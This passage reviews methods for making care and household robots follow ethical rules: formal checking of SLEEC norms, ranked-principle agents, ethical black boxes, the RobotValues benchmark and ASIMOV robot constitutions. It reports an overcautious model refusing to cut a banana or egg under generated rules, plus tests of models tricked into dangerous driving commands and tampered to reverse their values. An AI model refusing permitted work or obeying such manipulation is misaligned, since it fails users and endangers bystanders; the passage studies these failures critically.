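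"Undressed" is also vague, since a patient may be wearing a vest or a thin nightgown. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Someone would still have to decide how undressed a patient must be for the curtains to stay closed.

### How the software finds faults

To check rules automatically, a program needs an exact definition of what it means to obey them. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, define this using traces. A trace is a list of moments, each with a time, the events that happen then, and the values of measures such as whether the patient is undressed. If a rule requires event e within t minutes and its trigger occurs at time d, a trace obeys the rule only if e happens between d and d + t.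 If the rule instead forbids e during that period, e must not happen in it.

The program can then look for four kinds of fault.

| Fault | What the program looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which a rule applies and no continuation obeys every rule | Rules A and B when the patient is undressed |
| Redundancy | A rule that every trace already obeys if it obeys the others | A 30-minute limit that follows from a stricter rule |
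| Over-restriction | No trace obeys the rules and includes something the robot should be able to do | The robot must leave a fallen patient too early |
| Insufficiency | A trace obeys the rules but includes something people want to prevent | The robot dresses a patient with the curtains already open |

In Feng and colleagues' example of over-restriction, one rule requires the robot to call for support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the patient within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although the designers want it to stay for at least 30.

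The definition also shows details that are easy to miss in ordinary language. The program checks whether the patient is undressed when she makes her request, so if she asks at 9:00 and finishes dressing at 9:05, the repaired rule A does not require the robot to open the curtains until she asks again. A team might prefer the robot to remember the request.

In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) use software that translates the rules into a different formal language, tock-CSP. This is a notation for interacting processes in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. A model checker, a program that systematically explores the possible sequences of events, then looks for conflicts and redundancies between pairs of rules. An advantage of tock-CSP is that engineers can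 also use it to check the robot's design against the rules.

Checking rules in pairs can miss faults that involve three or more rules. Suppose one rule requires the robot to send an "open" signal as soon as a dressed patient makes a request, and another requires the curtains to open within 20 minutes of the signal. Together, these make a third rule redundant if it requires the curtains to open within 30 minutes of the request, but neither does so alone. Feng and colleagues' program finds such faults because it checks the whole set of rules together.

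### A fall and a smoke alarm

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply both programs to ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Potential users and their caregivers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define its tasks. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires a call within four minutes of finding someone on the floor. If the person does not agree to the call, the robot must not make one for four minutes.

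Suppose a resident falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off at 12:01. The robot must call by 12:03 but may not call before 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues suggest removing the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. But then, even without a fire, no rule would stop the robot from calling a minute after a resident refuses. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove the conflict, and it would keep the full four-minute ban when there is no alarm. Both changes pass the software's test, so the residents should choose between them.

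The second program found a more dangerous fault. An unconscious person cannot agree to anything, so the rule stopped the robot from calling for help for the people who needed it most. In the repaired version, the ban applies only when the person is responsive, so the robot needs a way to check this, such as asking "Are you okay?" and recognising a reply. Yet the safeguard that Calinescu and colleagues later describe for enforcing this rule in the running robot again blocks the call unless the person agrees. Engineers can therefore reintroduce a fault when they turn a corrected rule into code.

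A further check compares the rules with a model of the robot's control software. In one hypothetical design, the robot was fetching ingredients when the resident fell, and was slow to stop. The model checker returned a sequence of events in which five minutes passed before the call, although the rule allows only four. Engineers could correct this before building anything. Calinescu and colleagues also count cancelling a robot as a good outcome if no design can satisfy the rules. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) instead applies SLEEC rules while the robot operates.

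### What the case studies found

Feng and colleagues tested their program on 233 rules from nine projects, including a dressing robot, a drone that detects tree diseases, a factory robot, a system that directs emergency patients, and ALMI. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote the rules in small teams. The rule writers first reviewed the rules by hand, then went through the program's results with its developers.

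The program took less than a minute per project. It found 20 conflicts, 8 redundant rules, 2 cases of over-restriction and 38 of insufficiency that the teams accepted as real. These add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62. The teams dismissed another six warnings as false alarms. The conflicts are the most impressive result, because a manual review had missed them and they arose only in particular circumstances. Eight of them were in one project, on keeping drivers attentive.

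More than half of the faults were gaps in the rules, and adding a rule was the most common repair. But the program can find a gap only if someone has described the unwanted behaviour. If nobody on the team thinks of a visitor's privacy, the program will report no problem with it. The choice of participants is therefore especially important, but the eight people who wrote the rules were all co-authors of the paper, and none took part as a patient or resident. The co-authors who built the program were kept separate from those who wrote the rules, but the study did not compare the results with those of teams that spent the same time on a second manual review.

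The teams also wanted help choosing repairs. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) presents a program that uses a language model to help experts understand and resolve conflicts and redundancies. This could save time, but a busy team might accept the first repair it sees, such as the one-minute refusal, without noticing that it has made a moral choice.

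*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), by Getir Yaman and colleagues, translates rules for robots into a form that standard logic programs can process. Its two case studies are a dressing robot and a firefighting drone, with rules that lawyers and ethicists helped to identify. In one sample rule, the drone sounds an alarm when its camera starts, but flies home if a person is nearby. Neither requirement applies above 35°C, because such heat suggests a fire. On a very hot summer day, the drone could therefore film bystanders without warning them even if nothing was burning. A consistency check would not detect this problem because it involves no contradiction. The paper also calls for an ethical review of the whole system.

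### Proving that a robot picks the least bad plan

An older approach ranks principles instead of using separate exceptions. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues developed it for situations where every available plan may be wrong in some way. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes their system, Ethan. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. A separate decision-making program, called an agent, then compares the plans using the ranking for that context.

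*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) defines an ethical principle as a statement that the agent considers it wrong to make false, such as "nobody is in danger". An ethical policy is a finite set of principles ranked by importance, with ties allowed. The agent prefers plans that violate fewer principles and less important ones.

One test concerned an uncrewed aircraft that might have to land in an empty field or on a public road. If each of four plans may or may not be available, there are 16 combinations. A model checker can go through them all, whereas a test flight tries only one. The researchers used this method to show that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Alan Winfield summarise the general result that the agent never carries out a plan it "knows" is unethical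 if it has an ethical one, and otherwise chooses the least unethical plan.

A ranking can also reproduce the rule about the curtains. If preventing harm comes first, privacy second and autonomy third, the robot keeps the curtains closed for a calm, undressed patient, because privacy outranks autonomy. If she is highly distressed, keeping them closed would harm her, so the robot opens them. A ranking is shorter than a list of exceptions and always yields a choice, but it also applies to situations that nobody discussed. Suppose the patient wanted to make a video call from her bed in her nightgown. If the planner labelled the call a violation of privacy, the robot would refuse to start it under the same ranking. The team would then need a different ranking for calls or would have to return to writing exceptions.

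The word "knows" limits what the proof covers. The model checker examines only what the agent chooses, given its beliefs about the world and the labels on the plans. The aircraft may land in a field full of people if a camera mistakes the field for an empty one or the planner fails to label the plan as dangerous, and the proof will still be valid. The model checker also doesn't test whether the ranking is right. If an operator ranked damage to the aircraft above danger to people, it could prove that the aircraft always followed that ranking.

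Within these limits, the proof is useful because it rules out one source of error. Investigators who knew that the agent had chosen correctly given its beliefs could concentrate on the camera, the labels and the ranking. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends leaving a robot's main decisions to a program with explicit rules that a model checker can examine. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) considers a complete proof unrealistic for a complex robot, partly because some of its components learn from data, and treats verification as one kind of evidence.

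Later work on formal verification also uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith classify a robot's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use model checking to analyse how a drone behaves as its surroundings change.

### Records of what the robot did

After an accident or near miss, investigators need to find out what the robot perceived and why it acted as it did. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a device that, like an aircraft's flight recorder, securely stores data from the robot's sensors and motors along with its control decisions.

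Such a record is much like the traces that Feng and colleagues use, since both list events and measurements in chronological order. Investigators could therefore check a real incident against the SLEEC rules. If the robot broke a rule, the fault is probably in its software or hardware. If it obeyed every rule and someone was still hurt, the people who wrote the rules need to reconsider them.

The record can also threaten privacy. The dressing robot's record could store only that the software classified the patient as undressed, but then nobody could check whether the classification was right. Storing the camera image would make that check possible, but the loss of privacy would be a worse problem. Patients should have a say in this choice too, before the robot arrives.

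IEEE 7001, the IEEE's 2021 standard on transparency, defines testable levels of transparency from 0 to 5, whereas IEEE 7000 covers the process of finding and ranking values. The levels are defined separately for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses, because each group needs different information. For users, the lower levels cover manuals and training, and at higher levels the robot can explain what it has just done or what it would do in a given situation. The people who specify or build the robot choose which level it should meet. A manufacturer could therefore comply with the standard and still offer patients very little explanation, though buyers could use the levels to compare robots more easily.

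### Witnesses to a robot accident

Recorded data covers only what the robot detected, so investigators also need to talk to people. *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) studied what witnesses might contribute. In November 2020, the researchers held 22 online interviews in which each participant played a 70-year-old living in a retirement community in 2025. A researcher told the story using drawings, and participants decided what to do.

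In the story, the participant goes to meet a neighbour called Rose and finds her lying on the floor. Her robot, which should have detected the fall and raised an alert, stands nearby. If the participant speaks to it, it replies only that it cannot connect to the internet. Later, the manager asks the participant what happened.

All the participants tried to get medical help, and most tried to use Rose's robot to make the call or help in another way. Seven went back to their own flat to use the robot there. Seven tried to diagnose or fix the connection problem. This matters to investigators because a witness who restarts a robot may change the evidence. The manager questioned participants immediately after the scene, but they still left out details such as what they had said to Rose or how they had called for help. Several did not mention that the robot had spoken or moved closer, even when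 asked about it.

These gaps are a good argument for a recorder, but the study cannot show how reliable real witnesses are. Some participants may have left out details that seemed unimportant, or may not have been fully absorbed in a story told over a video call. Sixteen of the 22 were 35 or younger. Participants also knew the study was about robots, which may explain why only two checked whether Rose's door was unlocked, while several went to fetch their robot first. Webb and colleagues mainly wanted to test the interview method, and plan to use it alongside accidents staged in a laboratory.

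*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident involving a person wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Volunteers acted out the accident. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and compared their accounts with data from the black box to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it.

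In Rose's case, an investigation might find that the robot detected the fall but had no connection to call anyone. A rule requiring it to call for help within four minutes would then have been useless. The SLEEC language has an "otherwise" clause for such failures, so the residents could add a loud alarm as a fallback. With the current limit, the alarm would sound only after four minutes, so the residents might well want a shorter one.

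## Robots guided by learned models and written values

Residents can add a rule about a lost internet connection once they know it can happen, but a household robot will meet many situations that nobody has written a rule for. Roboticists increasingly use a vision-language model (VLM) to decide what the robot should do in these situations. A VLM is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and images that can describe a scene and suggest what to do next. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google system in which a VLM plans the steps of a task and a second model turns each step into movement.

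### Where the values come from

An engineer can read the 20-point penalty for a blocked bed directly from the hospital robot's MDP, but a VLM contains no such number. Its priorities depend on billions of learned parameters. Developers influence those priorities through training data, prompts (the instructions and background supplied with a request), and written principles. To find out how the model trades off a blocked bed against late medicine, an engineer has to test it on many such choices and record the results.

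A robot can also learn unintended values from its training data. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) sorts the sources of bias into four levels.

| Level | How bias arises |
|---|---|
| Data | The examples record biased behaviour or include too few people from some groups |
| Model | The robot learns to connect a protected characteristic with an action |
| Implementation | After deployment, nobody can work out why the robot treats people differently |
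| Socio-structural | Social attitudes and conditions shape how people build and teach the robot |

As with the Oxford drone, leaving protected characteristics out of the data does not solve the problem. A robot that learns to navigate from recordings of people walking may pick up differences between men and women from their paths alone, even if a person could not tell them apart that way.

A model can also exaggerate the bias in its data. Suppose human drivers stop for 60% of waiting pedestrians in one neighbourhood and 40% in another. A car that copied these rates would reproduce the gap, but one that always took the drivers' most common action in each neighbourhood would stop for everybody in the first and nobody in the second.

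### A benchmark of household conflicts

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark, RobotValues, for finding out which values learned models favour. It contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible robot actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could dry the floor before someone slips, or comfort her.

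Language models wrote each scene from a room, a time of day and the details of one respondent to the World Values Survey, such as age, country, household size and occupation. The respondents came from 64 countries. For every scene, the models proposed 17 actions, one for each value on a list combined from the HRI Value Compass and an earlier study of household robots. They then wrote how each person affected would react to each action, and used these reactions to name the value that the action put first. Finally, an image generator drew the scene from the robot's point of view.

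Another language model filtered the results at each stage, and one researcher spent about 30 hours removing flawed images. Just over half of the original 16,000 scenes remained. The filter agreed well with human judges on most individual criteria, but its overall decisions to accept or reject a scenario had an F1 score of only 0.68, so it probably let through some unrealistic scenes and discarded some good ones.

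The researchers tested ten openly available VLMs that roboticists use, most of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model chose the most appropriate action in every scene five times, with the options in a different order. Han and colleagues then gave each value i a strength wᵢ, using a formula for the probability that a model prefers value i to value j:

P(i over j) = wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ)

If safety had a strength of 3 and privacy a strength of 1, a model would choose the safety action over the privacy action 75% of the time. Safety and accommodation (fitting in with what people are doing) scored high across the models, while privacy and the protection of sensitive information scored low.

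The models preferred safety even though the researchers had told the scene-writing models to avoid situations in which an immediate danger determined the choice. But the researchers did not ask people to choose between the same actions, so the benchmark does not measure how far the models' priorities differ from those of the people who would live with the robot.

### Instructions that change little

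A household that cares more about privacy could tell the robot so. Han and colleagues tested this by instructing each model to put a particular value first. The table shows how often the model then chose an action that served this value, split by whether its usual choice already did.

| Model | Usual choice already served the value | Usual choice served another value |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 79.7% | 24.6% |
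| RLDX-1-VLM | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.3% | 20.7% |
| Molmo2-ER | 70.9% | 20.4% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 69.1% | 19.7% |
| Molmo2-8B | 76.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 77.8% | 18.5% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 78.7% | 17.6% |
| InternVL3-2B | 65.3% | 16.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 71.8% | 13.4% |
| Random choice | about 35% | about 20% |

When the instruction required a change, six of the ten models did worse than random choice. A model that ignored instructions and always made its usual choice would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so much of the gap between the columns probably comes from models repeating their usual choices.

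Part of the problem was that the models did not always identify which value an action served. But even when a model had correctly named the value, it followed a conflicting instruction only 16 to 29% of the time. Describing the value in terms of the particular scene, instead of with a general word such as "privacy", helped most models a little.

Further training helped much more. After the researchers trained the Qwen model on 70% of the scenes, its success with conflicting instructions in scenes it had not seen rose from 18% to 78%. Language models built the benchmark, so some of this gain may come from learning how those models label actions. On a separate test of value-based replies to written questions, the same training raised its score only from 48.0% to 53.5%.

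These results may not apply to the largest models, which generally follow instructions better. Han and colleagues left out Google's robotics model because testing it on so many images would have cost too much. But if a family's robot runs a small model onboard, typing "respect our privacy" may not change what the robot does.

### Reactions written by a model

RobotValues draws on VSD by basing its labels on the reactions of the people affected, but a language model wrote those reactions. The model receives a prompt describing the scene, the people and the possible actions, with instructions to give each person a stance (support, oppose, mixed or neutral) and a sentence or two in that person's voice. The list of stakeholders includes the robot, so the model writes reactions for it too.

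The prompt also instructs the model that every action should remain defensible under at least one reaction. This suits a benchmark that needs real dilemmas, but would be a serious flaw in a consultation. If a robot proposed to film a guest in the bathroom, everyone in the house might object, yet the prompt would push the model to include a reaction that defends it.

A design team could still use such a prompt to prepare for interviews. It is cheap, can produce situations from many kinds of household, and may help the team notice someone they forgot, such as a relative who is not in the room. In the Swiss nursing home, a model might well have predicted that relatives would dislike a robot that chats about family matters, but it could not have shown that all three relatives held this view or given permission on their behalf.

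The reactions may also be stereotypes, because the model is given only a few facts about each person. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the value labels and found that the reactions supported nearly all of them, but this check only compares one piece of generated text with another. Testing whether the reactions are realistic would require showing the scenes to people in those countries and comparing their answers with the generated reactions.

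### Constitutions for robots

Developers can also write principles for a model to apply to each decision. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call such a list a constitution in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. The best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws, from his fiction, which tell a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey orders unless this would cause harm, and to protect itself if the first two laws allow it. In 2009, roboticists said they could not use the laws because nobody knew how to program English sentences, but a developer can now put them in front of a request to a vision-language model (VLM).

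Researchers at Google DeepMind generated longer constitutions from photographs. They started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices and had a VLM propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child beside the robot. An image generator made the change. The VLM then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

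Software merged the rules, leaving out those that repeated or contradicted earlier ones. It could then amend each rule by generating a case in which the rule failed and adding an exception. For example, a robot that may never injure a human might refuse to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires it to minimise harm. Teams add exceptions to SLEEC rules in a similar way, but here a model both generates the cases and determines how the rule should change.

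Sermanet and colleagues created the ASIMOV benchmark to compare constitutions. Its questions cover images, accidents based on American hospital records, and ethical dilemmas. The model judges whether an instruction violates the constitution, and the score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements. In a second test, the researchers simulated tampering by telling the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

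| Constitution | Characters | Normal | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good person" rules, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

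The constitution with the highest average score is about as long as a short novel. In the normal test, it raised the score by only four points, and a much shorter text did slightly better. Part of this gain may be luck, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, and the top score in such a large group is likely to overstate how well the constitution works.

Detailed rules helped far more in the reversed test. A model with a distorted concept of a good person will misapply a rule about good people, but it can still detect whether a robot has left a fenced area. The score of 33.6% without a constitution makes the difference look larger than it is, because that model had to classify instructions as undesirable or not, which is the judgement it had been told to reverse.

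Automatic amendment did not always help, as with Asimov's laws. The rules also failed on everyday tasks. In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also rejected cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Another generated rule banned the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues therefore want people to edit each constitution for the place where the robot will work. A factory might require robots to freeze when anyone comes near, but a hospital robot with that rule would rarely be able to move.

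### Newer versions of ASIMOV

The second version of the benchmark also tests models on the limits of a robot's body. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025. The three strongest identified the likely injury in a written scene 92.3% of the time on average. They were much worse at predicting how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%.

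The models had the most trouble applying a stated limit to a picture. For example, a model might be told that the robot can lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with two, then asked to point to the objects the robot may lift. The models broke such limits in 38.6 to 75% of cases. More time to reason helped, and so did training on examples that worked through the limits step by step.

Newer models do far better on related tests. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives Google DeepMind's July 2026 figures for following safety instructions and noticing a person within one metre.

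| Model | Safety instructions | Person within one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |

Google released the model in the last row only about four months after the one in the first. A hospital that based its safety case on one version would have to repeat its tests on the next, because the same prompt can produce very different behaviour in a new version.

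The latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers models that direct other software. Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and calls a person when it is unsure. Utomo notes that Google DeepMind put the scores in a separate technical report rather than the launch announcement.

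All these versions mostly test physical safety. The 97.9% figure is for following safety instructions, and is little evidence of whether the same model would put a resident's privacy ahead of a tidy room.

### Written and formal values compared

Written values cover far more situations than formal rules. "Respect the patient's privacy" applies to a request to open the curtains, a video call, and a mirror that shows the bed from the corridor. The SLEEC rule covers only the curtains, so the team would need further rules for the video call and the mirror.

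Formal rules are more precise than written values. A two-minute limit means the same thing every time, whereas a model has to interpret words like "fragile" or "respectful", and its interpretation may shift when the wording changes slightly. Some of this vagueness is useful. A nurse would not want a robot to wait outside for permission when a patient is choking, and a sensible reading of "respect privacy" already allows the robot to enter.

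The largest difference is in what engineers can verify. A model checker can prove that the rules in a small set never conflict, but engineers can only test a learned model on examples. If a robot gets through 300 independent trials without violating a patient's privacy, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 1%. A robot that enters 200 rooms a day could still average up to two violations daily. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to ensure in a place as varied as a hospital.

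Stakeholders can discuss written values more easily than numerical penalties, because a resident can read a sentence and propose a better one. But residents are unlikely to read a constitution of 298,000 characters, and they cannot easily predict how a robot will apply even a short one. RobotValues raises a more basic doubt, that the robot may not change its behavior even when a resident gets the wording changed. When someone changes a numerical penalty, by contrast, an engineer can calculate what the robot will now do.

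### Letting a model propose and a rule refuse

Many designers combine the two. A learned model suggests actions, and a separate program removes those that break an explicit limit. If the model gives each action a in its list A a score s(a), and C is the set of actions that the rules allow, the robot takes

a\* = the action in A ∩ C with the highest s(a)

Suppose a household robot hears a thud from behind a closed bathroom door. The family's rule lets it enter without permission only if nobody answers within 30 seconds.

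| Proposed action | Model's score | Allowed at first? | Allowed after 30 seconds of silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight in | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Knock and ask | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Carry on vacuuming | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |

The robot knocks first and goes in if it hears nothing. The rule corrects the model's tendency to put safety before privacy, so the family does not have to retrain the model or rely on it to follow a prompt. The family needs only one rule because the model supplies the knowledge that a thud may mean a fall.

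This works because the model offered an alternative. A filter that can only block a single command would leave the robot standing outside while someone lay on the floor. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes existing filters written in temporal logic or special rule languages, because they stop the task along with explicit hazards and struggle with dangers that develop during the task. If oil starts to smoke while a robot is frying, blocking the next stir leaves the stove on. The rules therefore need duties as well as prohibitions, as SLEEC rules have.

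The filter can also be a second learned model. Sermanet and colleagues propose a "safety brain", an independent module that checks each command against a constitution before the robot's body carries it out. They did not build the whole system, but they tested the check on seven dangerous driving commands that attackers had tricked a model into giving, such as hitting a pedestrian. Without special prompts or a constitution, the second model caught five. It caught all seven when given some of the constitutions, and also without a constitution when the researchers had it reason step by step and warned it about tricks. This is weak evidence because every command was dangerous, so a checker that refused everything would also have caught all seven. A useful test would include harmless commands, to measure how often the checker wrongly blocks them.

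The bathroom rule still works only if the robot recognises a closed door and hears a faint answer. Designers can add more safeguards in case one fails. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The Robot Report describes an earlier Gemini model that reasons about safety before it acts and can trigger simpler systems on the robot, such as collision avoidance.

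If a camera misses 7% of the people who come close and a separate distance sensor misses 10%, the two together miss 0.07 × 0.10 = 0.7%, provided their errors are independent. A glass door or a cloud of steam could make both fail at once, which would raise the true figure.

Google DeepMind's robots are meant to stop when someone enters their working area, but the company warns in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), that this feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". It also tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare or transportation. A hospital therefore could not rely on this model to decide when a delivery robot should give way to a patient's bed, even if the hospital added its own filter.
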